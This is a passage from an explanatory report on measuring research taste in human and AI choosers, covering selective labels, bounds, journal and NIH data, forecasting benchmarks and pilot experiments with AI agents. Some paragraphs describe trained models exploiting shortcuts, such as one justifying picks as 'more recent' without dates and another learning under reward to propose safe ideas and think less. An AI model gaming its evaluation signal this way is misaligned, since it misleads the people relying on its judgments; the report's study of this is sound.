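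An evaluator can narrow the range by assuming that similar options have similar success rates. Under this assumption, the success rates of two options differ by at most L × d, where d is the distance between the options and L is a number the evaluator chooses. Suppose the funder has never run one kind of proposal, the nearest kind it has tried succeeds 30% of the time, and L × d is 20 percentage points. The untried kind would then succeed between 10% and 50% of the time, which puts the overall base rate between 34% and 42%. The evaluator should try several values of L and report how the answer changes.

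Deciding what counts as a small distance between research directions is difficult, and Khan and colleagues leave that choice to people who know the subject. Two loan applicants with similar incomes and debts are probably similar risks, but two proposals to detect lying in a language model might share a method, a dataset and a budget and still differ in the one idea that makes the first work. The assumption that neighbouring proposals behave alike is also least believable for an unusual proposal, which people often put forward because they think it will behave differently.

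Inferring the missing outcomes from the experts' agreement would mean counting all 50 as failures. The base rate would then be 32%, the end of the range that makes the funder look best. De-Arteaga and colleagues accept that the observed outcomes alone aren't enough to determine whether the experts are right.

### Comparing strict and lenient choosers

If several people choose from similar proposals, one person may accept proposals like those another rejects. Lakkaraju et al. used this in *The Selective Labels Problem* to compare an algorithm with judges who differ in how often they grant bail. Their method, called contraction, does not require propensities.

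Suppose a funder has three programme officers and deals each of them 100 proposals at random from the same pool:

| Officer | Funded | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 33 | 27 | 55% |
| B | 30 | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| C | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |

To compare an AI system with Officer B, the evaluator would:

1. Take the 100 proposals that went to Officer A, who is the most lenient.
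2. Set aside the 40 that A rejected, since they have no outcomes.
3. Have the AI system rank the 60 that A funded.
4. Drop the 30 it ranks lowest, which leaves 30, the number that B funded.
5. Count the failures among those 30 and divide by 100.

If 12 of the 30 failed, the AI system's failure rate is 12% of all proposals received, against 15% for Officer B. Both funded 30, so the AI system also had three more successes, though with so few proposals, luck could easily explain the difference. The evaluator does not need to know why Officer A funded what she did. The proposals were dealt at random, so A's 100 are comparable with B's, and the outcomes of the 60 she funded are on record.

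This comparison leaves out the proposals that A rejected, however. Suppose the AI system's top 30 of all 100 proposals included ten that A rejected and twenty that A funded, 8 of which failed. Contraction replaces the ten rejected proposals with the system's next ten choices from A's list, 4 of which failed, bringing the total to 12. If the system had been free to fund its original 30, it could have had anywhere from 8 to 18 failures, depending on how those ten turned out. Officer B's 15 falls within that range. Rambachan and colleagues observe that contraction returns a single point from the range that the data allow. It scores an AI system that may only choose from proposals Officer A has already approved. That is useful for a funder who plans to use the system that way, but it doesn't measure whether the system would identify good directions that A misses.

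The method also can't estimate how well the AI system would do if it funded more than 60% of proposals, because no officer funded that large a share.

### Bounds from several choosers

Chen and colleagues treat the choice of officer as an instrumental variable, which is something that affects which proposals get funded but has no other connection with how they would turn out. Proposals are dealt to the three officers at random, so their pools have the same base rate, apart from chance differences, and each officer's record limits what that rate could be.

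Officer A found 33 successes in 100 proposals, so the base rate is at least 33%. Her 27 failures mean that it is at most 73%. Officer C had only 10 successes, which adds nothing to the lower limit, but his 40 failures show that at most 60% of the pool was good. The evaluator takes the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit:

33% ≤ base rate ≤ 60%

C's poor record narrows the range from above, because his failures reveal how many bad proposals there were to find. C succeeded 20% of the time, while random picking would have succeeded at least 33% of the time, so his choices were worse than chance. The worst-case bounds for a single chooser could never show that. With only 100 proposals per officer, luck would produce a gap that large roughly one time in 25, so the funder should look at more of C's decisions before drawing a firm conclusion. Similarly, an officer could show skill by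 succeeding more than 60% of the time. Neither A nor B does, so the data don't show whether their choices were better or worse than chance.

With one more assumption, an instrumental variable can give an exact figure instead of a range. For two officers, the formula that Chen and colleagues derive reduces to

base rate = difference in successes / difference in number funded

Officer A funded 30 more proposals than B and had 18 more successes, so the formula gives a base rate of 18/30 = 60%. This treats the extra 30 proposals as typical of the whole pool, which is correct only if the gap in leniency between the two officers has nothing to do with how promising a proposal is. The assumption fails for A and C, because officers differ in skill as well as strictness. A funded 10 more proposals than C and had 23 more successes, which gives an impossible base rate of 230%. The evaluator wants to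 measure differences in skill, so a formula that assumes there are none is of little use here.

Chen and colleagues consider the assumption too strong for many real cases. In their loan experiment, the method based on bounds outperformed the one based on the exact formula, even when they generated the data so that the assumption held. They suggest the reason is that the ratio in the formula is hard to estimate.

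A related shortcut is to assume that lenient choosers accept everything strict ones accept, plus some others. Rambachan and colleagues call this particularly unlikely when the comparison is between randomly assigned decision-makers. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with three judges who decide whether people were negligent. The most severe judge finds 59% of people liable, including 95% of the negligent and 5% of the careful. The least severe finds 51% liable, including 55% of the negligent and 45% of the careful. Ranking these judges by severity alone would miss the much larger difference in their accuracy.

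*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* avoids that assumption. It starts from an imaginary judge who releases nearly everyone, so hardly any of her outcomes are missing, and uses the variation among real judges to estimate the average risk. The equivalent in research would be an officer who funds almost everything. The most lenient officer in the example funds 60%, and many real funders accept a much smaller share, so the evaluator would have to extrapolate a long way from a few data points.

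### Do research choosers face the same proposals?

All of these comparisons depend on the officers receiving similar pools of proposals. Courts sometimes assign cases to judges at random, but research organisations usually send a proposal to whoever knows the subject. An officer who handles a crowded, well-understood field may receive more good proposals than one who handles a speculative field, and her lower failure rate would then reflect her field. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe the same problem at a child-protection hotline, where staff on nights and weekends may get very different calls from those that come in on other shifts. If the record describes the proposals well, the evaluator can compare officers within a field, but each comparison then uses fewer decisions.

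The chooser must also affect the outcome only by accepting or rejecting. Chen and colleagues can assume this because the officer's decision in their setting only determines whether anyone sees an outcome that is already fixed. The assumption often fails in research. If Officers A and B have the same budget, each of A's 60 projects gets half as much money as each of B's 30. A direction that fails under A might have succeeded under B, so the two records do not describe the same potential outcomes. Officers who advise the teams they fund cause the same problem.

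A large funder with many officers and standard grants could meet these conditions by randomly assigning similar applications to its officers. The safety team could not do this because it has one committee, ten proposals a year and no other decision-maker to compare it with. The team can calculate worst-case bounds from its own log, but it can narrow them only by finding out more about the seven proposals it turned down.

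## Finding rejected directions that someone else pursued

Sometimes another group takes up a direction that a chooser turned down, and its result can stand in for one of the missing outcomes. To find such results for the safety team's seven rejected proposals, an evaluator would:

1. Start from the proposals as the team recorded them when it chose.
2. Search papers, grant databases and public code for later attempts, and ask other laboratories about attempts they never published.
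3. Ask someone who doesn't know how the attempts turned out to decide which ones are close enough to a proposal to count.
4. Note who made each attempt, when, and with what budget.
5. Judge each result by the measure of success that the team wrote down, not by the one in the other group's paper.

Suppose the search finds attempts at three of the seven rejected directions, and two of them worked. One of the team's own three picks also succeeded, so the base rate across all ten directions is between 30% and 70%, compared with 10% to 80% before the search. The team's success rate was 33%, so its edge over random picking is at most 3 points, compared with at most 23 before the search.

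The evaluator can also use these results to compare the team with an AI system. If the system would have picked one of the three proposals that the team rejected but others tried, the evaluator can see how that pick turned out.

All of this assumes that the team would have got the same result as the other group. Studies of journals and funders, which reject thousands of papers and proposals a year, show several ways that assumption fails.

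### Manuscripts that other journals published

Manuscripts are the easiest rejected options to trace, because the same work often appears in another journal within a year. Unlike someone choosing a research direction, however, an editor sees the results before deciding. An editor who sorts manuscripts well may therefore have no special ability to pick directions in advance.

*The Validity of Peer Review in a General Medicine Journal* traced 331 articles the journal had rejected and found 243 of them (73%) in 84 other journals. The 128 articles the journal accepted averaged 8.1 citations in the three years after publication, compared with 5.2 for all submissions, including those never published.

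*Outcome of Manuscripts Rejected From Intensive Care Medicine* reports a wider gap. Of 983 rejected articles, 485 (49%) later appeared in other journals, and only 13 gathered more than five citations in a year. Of the 110 articles that the journal published in 2013, 80 passed that mark. The editors were clearly better than chance at predicting citations. But they rejected so many more articles than they accepted that even a low error rate meant turning down 13 (14%) of the 93 articles that passed the mark.

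Readers may cite well-known journals more, whatever the quality of the work. Of the intensive care journal's rejected articles that appeared elsewhere, 91% went to journals with a lower impact factor (the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles). *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* allows for this difference between journals by comparing rejected manuscripts with the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. The rejected manuscripts still received only 40.3% as many citations as the median paper.

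*Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* found something similar at a journal of social simulation. Of the rejected manuscripts it traced, 57% went to journals with a higher impact factor, yet only 38% of these received more citations than the first journal's own articles from the same year, so journal reputation probably doesn't explain the whole gap in citations. Still, 38% is a lot of exceptions, and some were cited far more than others. The rejected manuscripts that later appeared in journals averaged 13.7 citations with a standard deviation of 28.5, so a few did far better than the rest. Among rejected research directions, those few may be worth more than all the others combined.

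### Attempts that never reach print

An evaluator who counts only published attempts will usually overrate the rejected options. At the general medicine journal, 88 rejected articles never turned up in another journal. Leaving them out, instead of counting them as having no citations, raises the rejected group's average citation count by 36%. The missing articles also weren't a random sample, since articles that editors sent to reviewers before rejecting were 1.5 times as likely to appear later as those they rejected straight away.

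The problem is worse for research directions, because a direction that fails may not produce a manuscript at all. Suppose other groups try 100 directions that a funder rejected, and 20 of them work. If the groups publish 90% of their successes and 30% of their failures, the evaluator will find 18 successes and 24 failures. The rejected directions then appear to succeed 43% of the time, more than twice the true rate, which makes the funder's judgment look much worse than it was.

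Grant databases help because they list projects when they begin. The evaluator can then see which projects never led to a paper and ask the researchers what happened. If nobody answers, the outcome is still unknown, and the evaluator should go back to worst-case bounds for that direction.

Rejection can also improve the work, so a later success may be partly due to the rejection. Authors who read a critical review may fix the problem before they submit elsewhere. The general medicine journal's rejected articles appeared an average of 8.8 months later than the ones it accepted, which left time for changes.

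The evaluator can compare the rejected proposal with the version that succeeded. Suppose the safety team rejected the sabotage tests because it thought they were too unrealistic. If another laboratory succeeded only after making the tests more realistic, the team may have been right to reject the original proposal. If the tests worked as first proposed, the team's objection was wrong.

### Grants below the usual cut-off

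Funders choose before the results exist, so their decisions are closer to the safety team's. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a large public funder of medical research, has reviewers score applications and converts the scores to percentiles, where lower is better. It mostly funds the best-ranked applications.

Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, studied 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008 for the NIH's most common type of grant. The NIH funded 17.4% of them. It funded about 95% of those with review scores in the best 10 percentiles, 57% of those between the 15th and 20th, and 3% of those between the 35th and 40th.

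The few grants with poor scores let an evaluator see the results of projects that the NIH would normally have turned down. But NIH staff picked them because something stood out, and then negotiated changes with the applicants. The worse the score, the more the final budget and duration differed from what the applicants had asked for. Staff could also have applicants correct or drop flawed experiments. A revised project's success therefore doesn't show that the reviewers were wrong about the original proposal.

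This would make the reviewers look worse than they were. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) describes an opposite effect. Funded applications with scores worse than the usual cut-off often get less money and get it later, which could hurt their results and make the reviewers look better. Nobody has established which effect is larger.

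An unexpected increase in a funder's budget, such as the NIH's from the 2009 US stimulus, is a better opportunity because it lets the funder accept many applications that would have narrowly missed the cut-off, rather than a handful of exceptions. The evaluator should still check how staff chose the extra grants and whether they were the same size and length as ordinary ones.

### Why scores predict so little among the winners

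Researchers have also disagreed about whether review scores predict results among grants the NIH funded. Li and Agha (2015) analysed more than 130,000 such grants from 1980 to 2008 and concluded that those with better scores were consistently more productive. Fang and colleagues used the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because worse scores now rarely win funding. Among these grants, the score accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations.

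They also divided the grants into a more-cited half and a less-cited half. When one grant was picked at random from each half, the more-cited one had the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even among the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations.

Both findings can be true because a correlation shrinks when the data cover only a narrow band of scores, an effect called restricted range. Lindner and Nakamura give an example from pilot training. Across all applicants, scores on a screening test correlated 0.64 with completing the training. When only the top-scoring 13% could enter, the correlation fell to 0.18. The test was as good as before, but the remaining trainees had similar scores, so most of the differences in how they did came from things the test didn't measure.

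If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the narrow correlation is

r_narrow = k × r / √(1 − r² + k² × r²)

where r is the correlation across all applicants and k is the standard deviation of the scores in the narrow group divided by that in the full group. Percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29. In the grants that Fang and colleagues kept, it was about 5.6, so k is about 0.19. They found a correlation of roughly 0.09. Working backwards, we would expect this if the correlation across all applications were about 0.4, which would make the scores quite useful for a first screening.

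The calculation behind that 0.4 shows only that a weak correlation among winners is compatible with good judgment about which applications to reject. It is not an estimate of how good the reviewers are, because it assumes that a line fitted to the best fifth of applications also holds for the other four fifths, most of which have no results.

A weak relationship can also matter to a funder with thousands of grants. In the data from Fang and colleagues, average citations fall by 9.6 for each percentile, or about 180 between the 1st and the 20th, while about half of the grants had fewer than 128 citations in total. But part of this decline may not reflect the reviewers' judgment. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while the cut-off became stricter, so later grants tended to have both better scores and more citations.

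Fang and colleagues conclude that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and a lottery could then choose among them. Lindner and Nakamura conclude that nobody has properly tested the reviewers, because that would require funding applications at random from the whole range of scores. These conclusions are compatible, since the proposed lottery covers only the top applications.

Restricted range also affects evaluations of the safety team. If its first choice does no better than its third, that is only weak evidence against the team's taste, because all three picks came from the top of a list of ten.

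### Asking a model which of two finished ideas won

If AI researchers test models only on ideas that somebody has already tried, they can know the outcome of every idea. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two methods and asked which had scored better on a set of benchmarks. They took both methods from the comparisons in a single paper, because papers differ in details such as data processing. The method that won on more of the benchmarks counted as the better idea.

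They collected 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Each test pair included at least one idea published after the training cutoff of their main model, GPT-4.1. With no special training, GPT-4.1 got about 52% right. After they trained it on the 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching papers, it got 77% right. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a changed answer counted as wrong. Guessing separately each time would therefore score 25% on average, and guessing once and repeating the answer would score 50%.

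As a human baseline, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 of the pairs, with five people on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). The best expert on each topic, picked after the fact, reached 60%. With only 45 pairs, the system's 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 77%, so its lead over the experts is promising but uncertain. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, much less than a team would spend choosing a year's work.

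Wen and colleagues also report an accuracy of 63.6% on unpublished ideas. They started with 35 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, half from an AI agent and half from human experts. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. Each pair consisted of one new idea and its baseline, the existing method it was supposed to beat, so the system never compared two new ideas with each other. Removing ties left 33 pairs, and the system got 21 right.

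The confidence interval for that result is about 47% to 78%, so the system may have done no better than guessing. An evaluator would also want to know how often the new idea lost, because if the baselines won 21 of the 33 comparisons, someone who always bet against new ideas would have matched the system. Still, this set has an advantage over the larger one because it could include ideas that weren't good enough to publish.

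*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) presents a larger set of 11,488 pairs built from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their score on a benchmark. A small model with 8 billion parameters, trained on the task, got 77.1% of the 869 test pairs right. GPT-5 got 61.1% without training on the task. Guessing afresh each time would again give 25%. The main results include no human baseline.

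The 77.1% comes from test ideas from the same years as the training ideas, so it does not measure how well the model predicts future research. Mule and colleagues also tested their models on 705 pairs from other fields, using results published in 2024 or later. Their best trained model scored 49% on these, and GPT-5 scored 46%. Mule and colleagues' best model scored 67.5% on the test pairs from Wen and colleagues, so some of what it learned carries over to pairs that other people collected.

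A model can't do well on these tests just by picking the ideas that became popular, but other shortcuts might work. Authors tend to publish a method when it beats the older ones, so a model could score well by favouring whichever idea seems newer. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy whether the newer idea had won or lost. Most of the models that Mule and colleagues trained did favour newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One learned to justify its choices by calling an idea "more recent", even when the descriptions contained no dates.

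Choosing between two methods for the same benchmark is also a much smaller decision than choosing between a lie detector and a set of sabotage tests. The descriptions in both sets came from finished papers, whose authors had worked out details that a proposal would leave open. High accuracy on these pairs is therefore evidence that a model can help rank methods once people have chosen a problem.

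### Scoring a match with what the field did next

Another group of tests doesn't require anyone to have tried the alternatives. Evaluators give a model the literature up to a cutoff date, ask it what research should or will come next, and compare its answer with what researchers published afterwards.

In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose five ideas for each of 52 machine-learning topics at each of 12 monthly cutoffs. Another model then checked whether papers from roughly the next four months matched the ideas. In the best setup, at least one of the five ideas matched a paper 95% of the time. But the vaguest ideas matched about twice as often as the most specific ones (40.6% versus 20.5%). Li and colleagues say that a match does not measure an idea's scientific value.

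*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sets 500 tasks that involve larger decisions, such as ranking research options for a team at a given date. One answer scored 0.892 out of 1 for how well earlier evidence supported it, but only 0.200 for agreement with the later literature. It had ranked the evaluation of embodied AI (such as robots) last because the tools were immature, while the answer key ranked it first. The answer would still have scored 0.200 if researchers had then rushed into the area and lost a year to immature tools, which would have made it good advice. Tian and colleagues write that they did not intend the benchmark to automate decisions about research priorities.

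A small example shows how far a matching score can depart from good judgment. Suppose a field has 100 possible directions:

| | Would work | Would not work |
|---|---|---|
| The field pursues it | 12 | 18 |
| Nobody pursues it | 21 | 49 |

Suppose an imitator knows which 30 directions the field will pursue, but not which will work, and picks ten of them at random. All ten match what the field did, and on average four work. A perfect judge instead picks ten at random from the 33 directions that would work, and on average only 36% of those match. The imitator therefore scores far higher on matching, even though all of the judge's picks work. Picking any of the 21 good directions that nobody took counts the same as picking one of the 49 bad ones.

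The score could rise because people follow the model. If thousands of researchers asked the same AI system what to work on, many of its suggestions would appear in the next year's papers whether or not they were good.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether ideas that nobody pursued were any good. They had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature published through 2025, then compared them with 2026 papers in four areas of AI research. They also compared the 2026 papers with one another to set a human baseline. The models reached about 26% of that baseline for the sources they cited and 18% for their ideas.

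Those percentages don't mean that the models have a fifth or a quarter of human taste. The human papers scored only 11% to 14% on matching one another's ideas. Their authors could also read other work from 2026 as it appeared, while the models could search only older literature. A fairer human baseline would ask researchers to write proposals at the end of 2025 and score them the same way.

Zhong and colleagues then asked eleven reviewers to rate 192 documents without telling them which were AI proposals and which were summaries of 2026 papers. The average rating for expected success, out of 100, was 71 for the human papers, 54 for the AI proposals that matched a human paper, and 47 for the unmatched proposals. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions rather than overlooked opportunities.

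This is some evidence against the idea that the models were ahead of the field, but nobody carried out the proposals. The reviewers also guessed that 86% of the AI proposals were AI-generated, which may have affected their ratings. In the study by Wen and colleagues, experts did no better than chance at predicting which of two methods had worked. An average over 48 unmatched proposals could also hide one or two excellent ones.

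The same experiment gives a reason to doubt that matching human ideas indicates quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but received the lowest overall rating from reviewers, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer and received the highest, 46.9. We would expect the opposite if matching measured taste, though the exact ratings are uncertain because reviewers saw only about 16 proposals from each model.

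Citations have a similar problem. *PreScience* (2026), another forecasting benchmark, includes predicting how many citations a paper will receive. Evaluators who can't wait for the final count can use citation velocity, the number of citations a paper gains per month. Both measures favour crowded fields, where more people are writing papers that could cite the work. Lindner and Nakamura add that scientists often choose what to cite because it supports their own argument, and that even papers with more than 1,000 citations are often not reproducible. Citations also can't be used to score a direction that nobody pursued, because there is no paper to cite.

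Predicting the field is still useful to a funder, partly because it shows which directions can be left to others. If another group will publish a result in four months anyway, the safety team can bring it forward by at most four months. The team can add much more by picking a good direction that nobody else would have taken, but a matching score would give it no credit for that choice.

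## Running small pilots of every option

The safety team may be able to run a pilot of each of its ten proposals, instead of waiting for another laboratory to try the ones it rejected. A pilot is a small experiment meant to show whether a direction deserves a full attempt. The team doesn't have enough staff time for ten full attempts, but if each pilot takes one engineer two weeks, all ten take about 5 person-months, compared with 18 for the lie detector alone.

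To score the team's ranking with pilots, an evaluator would:

1. Collect the ranking, along with the team's probability that each pilot will reach a stated result.
2. Give every pilot the same budget.
3. Hand all ten to an executor who has not seen the ranking.
4. Run all ten, including the one the team ranked last.
5. Ask someone else to rerun the analysis and judge the results, also without seeing the ranking.
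6. Compare the results with the ranking.

Both proposals in each of the 45 pairs then have a result, at least at pilot scale. The evaluator can also compare the team's picks with random picks from the same ten proposals, and doesn't need the bounds or weights that past records require.

Someone other than the chooser should run the pilots, because people tend to work harder on ideas they like, and that extra effort alone can make their ranking come true. Even a neutral executor affects the results. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4.5 Sonnet proposed ideas for improving a training method. 84% of the ideas ran and gave a result when the same model wrote the code, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it. Using one executor for the whole choice set keeps this difference out of the comparison, although an executor who is weak at one kind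 of work will still make proposals of that kind look bad.

### Six models, seven papers, 415 experiments

Kanke used this procedure to test AI agents in October 2026. The six models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. Each model received seven language-processing papers and their code, one paper at a time. All seven had appeared in August or September 2026, so there was little follow-up work for a model to find and copy.

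For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments that could each lead to a larger study. For each experiment, it registered a hypothesis, a method and one possible event, such as a statistic rising above a threshold. Once these were fixed, it estimated the probability of each event and ranked the experiments from most to least worth pursuing. The model was told that all five would run regardless of rank.

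Every model did this twice per paper, once as a single researcher and once as a team in which two copies drafted experiments, a third criticised the drafts, and a lead chose and revised the final five. One model's provider refused its requests on one paper, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments.

Separate copies of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the executors, wrote the code. Each executor saw the paper and the one experiment it had to build, but not the forecasts, the ranking or the other four experiments. It had a machine with one GPU for at most 45 minutes. Kanke then deleted the executor's results and reran its evaluation on a fresh machine. The executors delivered 412 of the 415 experiments.

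Three models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7) audited the results without knowing who had proposed or built each experiment. They judged whether the code followed the registration and whether the evidence was valid, and ranked each set of five experiments by research value. They found that 18% of the experiments built by Claude Opus 5.5 were unsound, compared with 3% of those built by GPT-6.1 Sol. Kanke had assigned all five experiments in a set to the same model to build, so this gap should not have distorted the comparisons within a set.

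A set of five cost about $15 for a single researcher and $24 for a team, including proposals, code and reruns. Of the 415 experiments, 194 counted as sound, valuable and new.

### Forecasts and first choices

Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score, on which lower is better:

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Base rate: how often events occurred on the other six papers | 0.240 |
| A fresh copy of the agent's model, given only the paper and the registrations | 0.198 |
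| The agent that proposed the experiments | 0.192 |
| Mean forecast of all six models, given only the paper and the registrations | 0.179 |

The agents beat the base rate, so they had some ability to predict which events would occur. But searching the literature and having access to the paper's code gave them no measurable advantage over a fresh copy of the same model. The difference was 0.006, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.021 in the agents' favour to 0.009 against them. The lack of a clear advantage may be partly because each registration had to contain everything a separate executor would need. The average of six forecasts scored 0.179, the same as the best single reader, GPT-6 Astra.

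The rankings are closer to what we mean by research taste. In 38% of sets, an agent's first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick. This comparison is possible only because the experiments the agents ranked last were also run.

However, an agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite only 3 percentage points more often than the experiment the agent had written first (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The data therefore don't show that ranking the five experiments added anything to the order in which the agent thought of them, but seven papers are too few to rule out an advantage of 15 points, which would be well worth having.

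The agents may have already used their judgment by writing down a good idea first. Alternatively, agents and auditors may both like obvious experiments. Kanke had all six models list follow-up experiments after reading only the paper. Of the experiments that agents wrote first, 61% matched something on these lists, compared with 35% of those they wrote fifth, and the auditors tended to rank matching experiments higher. The four larger models worked eight times in all on one paper, whose appendix argued that a faster way of generating text was correct, and each time they began with the same check of that argument.

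The agents' first choices also came out as they had registered more often than their last choices did (47% versus 29%). But the first choices were sound, valuable and new no more often than a random pick.

All of these labels come from models. The auditors had seen the outcomes when they judged value, and two of the three were also contestants and executors. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of auditors scored between 0.56 and 0.69 on research value, but only between 0.09 and 0.32 on whether an experiment had followed its registration. Kanke tested the auditors once by planting defects in copies of ten experiments. They caught eight and raised no false alarms on the originals, which is reassuring but comes from a single paper.

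There is also no human baseline, so we can't tell whether 38% is good. *TasteVal*, another benchmark from October 2026, compares models with 24 researchers who worked under the same budgets, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the researchers at 40 GPU-hours. But *TasteVal* gives everyone the same problem and measures how well they design experiments on it, so it doesn't measure how well they choose a problem.

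Finally, the agents' rankings had no consequences. An agent might rank more carefully if it had to spend its own limited budget on its first choice. Nobody has run the larger studies that the experiments were meant to justify, so the 38% measures only skill at picking small experiments.

### Strict and lenient thresholds

The four experiments mentioned earlier, with thresholds of 5 and 8 percentage points, all supported the same hypothesis. An evaluator who scored choosers by whether the registered event occurred would still mark down the agent that had set the strictest test.

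The same problem affects comparisons between models. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually required one end of a confidence interval to pass the threshold, which is a stricter test than requiring only the estimate to pass. Their events occurred in 25% of their sound experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 rarely used the stricter test, and their events occurred in 52%. These rates reflect how the models set thresholds as well as how good their ideas were.

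Strict thresholds can also make a forecaster look better than it is, because a low Brier score is easier to get when few events occur. GPT-6 Astra had the best Brier score on its own experiments, 0.120, but only 20% of its events occurred. Always forecasting 20% would have scored 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, so Astra's score was a quarter lower. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.222 with an event rate of 55%, about a tenth lower than the 0.248 it would have got by always forecasting 55%. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.251, worse than the 0.206 it would have got by always forecasting its own event rate of 29%.

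The evidence can also be inconclusive when an event occurs, as the reviewers found in 20% of the sound experiments whose events had occurred. It is better to ask reviewers who haven't seen the ranking how large and how certain the effect was, and then compare the ranking with their answers.

### Using pilots to decide what gets a full run

Automated research systems often use pilots to decide what to run next. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes several hypotheses, sorts them into groups, and records what each hypothesis predicts. It then runs one pilot per group, compares the results with the predictions, and gives only the best-supported group a full run. If no pilot gives adequate evidence, the system can decline to choose.

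In the run they describe in detail, the system had three hypotheses about classifying short texts. It sorted them into two groups and tested each group on only 10 news items. If one method classifies 80% of items correctly and another 70%, and each is tested on its own 10 items, the better method scores higher about 60% of the time, ties 18% of the time, and scores lower 22% of the time.

The losing group never gets a full run, so the problem of selective labels returns one stage later, and nobody finds out if a pilot was misleading. Ren and colleagues report that their system scored 86% on a benchmark of 25 machine-learning topics, compared with about 60% for two other systems. They did not test it without its pilots, so we can't tell how much the pilots contributed.

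Si and colleagues instead ran every idea that models proposed for two tasks, training a small language model faster and improving a method for teaching another small model mathematics. An automated executor wrote the code and ran 50 or 80 ideas per round, and later rounds built on earlier results. Within ten rounds, the best idea for the mathematics task raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best entry from students on a Stanford course (68.8%). On the other task, the models cut training time from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

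With a result for every idea that ran, we can see what a cautious chooser would have missed. On the training-speed task, Si and colleagues compared ideas that only changed existing settings with ideas that needed new algorithms. GPT-5's changes to settings averaged an error score (loss) of 3.254, and its new algorithms averaged a much worse 3.894. But its best new algorithm reached 3.170, which was better than the 3.195 from its best change to settings. Someone who chose only the kind of idea with the better average would have missed the best idea.

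Si and colleagues also used the results as rewards to train a model to propose better ideas. An idea whose code failed to run earned zero. The average result improved, but the best result did not. On the mathematics task, average accuracy rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds of training, counting failed runs as zero. The model had learned to propose safe ideas. On the training-speed task, two simple ideas made up 51 of its 128 proposals at the start and 119 of 128 near the end. Ideas that the model had thought about for longer failed to run more often, and Si and colleagues suspect that this taught the model to think less. A laboratory gives a person or a machine the same incentive to propose safe ideas if it grades them by the average result of their pilots.

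Foster and colleagues tested whether pilots help an agent spend a fixed budget. Their agent had 24 hours on one GPU to build a good machine-learning program for each of 20 tasks. At each step it wrote 15 candidate changes and ran one of them in full. The scores below are averages on a scale where 1 equals the best published result:

| How the agent picked among the 15 candidates | Score |
|---|---|
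| At random | 0.684 |
| A model read the candidates and earlier results | 0.711 |
| The model also saw results from five-minute pilots | 0.729 |
| Ran all 15 in full and kept the best, with the extra time free | 0.748 |

Choosing by reading the candidates captured about 40% of the gain available from running them all, and adding pilots raised this to about 70%. But pilots used up part of the 24 hours, and the agent that ran them took 15.5 hours to reach the random picker's final score, compared with 14.9 hours for the agent that only read. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either method had about a 59% chance of beating a run with random picking, and both confidence intervals only just excluded 50%. The evidence that choosing carefully helps is modest, and it isn't clear that pilots are worth the time they take when a good reader is available.

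### Do pilots predict full results?

A pilot is useful for scoring a choice of direction only if its result resembles the result of the full attempt. Suppose that pilot results and full results each follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) across directions, and that the correlation between them is r. If we take two directions at random, the difference between their pilot results and the difference between their full results also have correlation r. The chance that both differences point the same way, so that the pilots put the two directions in the right order, is

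1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. The model also gives a figure for how well the winner will do. The best of ten pilots is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and its full result is expected to be r times that.

| Correlation r | Chance of ordering two directions correctly | Expected full result of the best of ten pilots, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|
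| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 0.77 |
| 0.81 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.54 |

If pilot results have a correlation of 0.5 with full-scale results, they rank one pair of directions in three in the wrong order. The direction with the best pilot will also usually do worse at full scale than its pilot suggested, because part of its success was luck or peculiar to the small scale.

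Small training runs are among the better pilots. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues trained language models on 25 collections of text to see whether results from small models could predict which collection would be best for a larger one. The ranking at 150 million parameters put about 80% of pairs of collections in the same order as the ranking at 1 billion, which corresponds to an r of 0.81.

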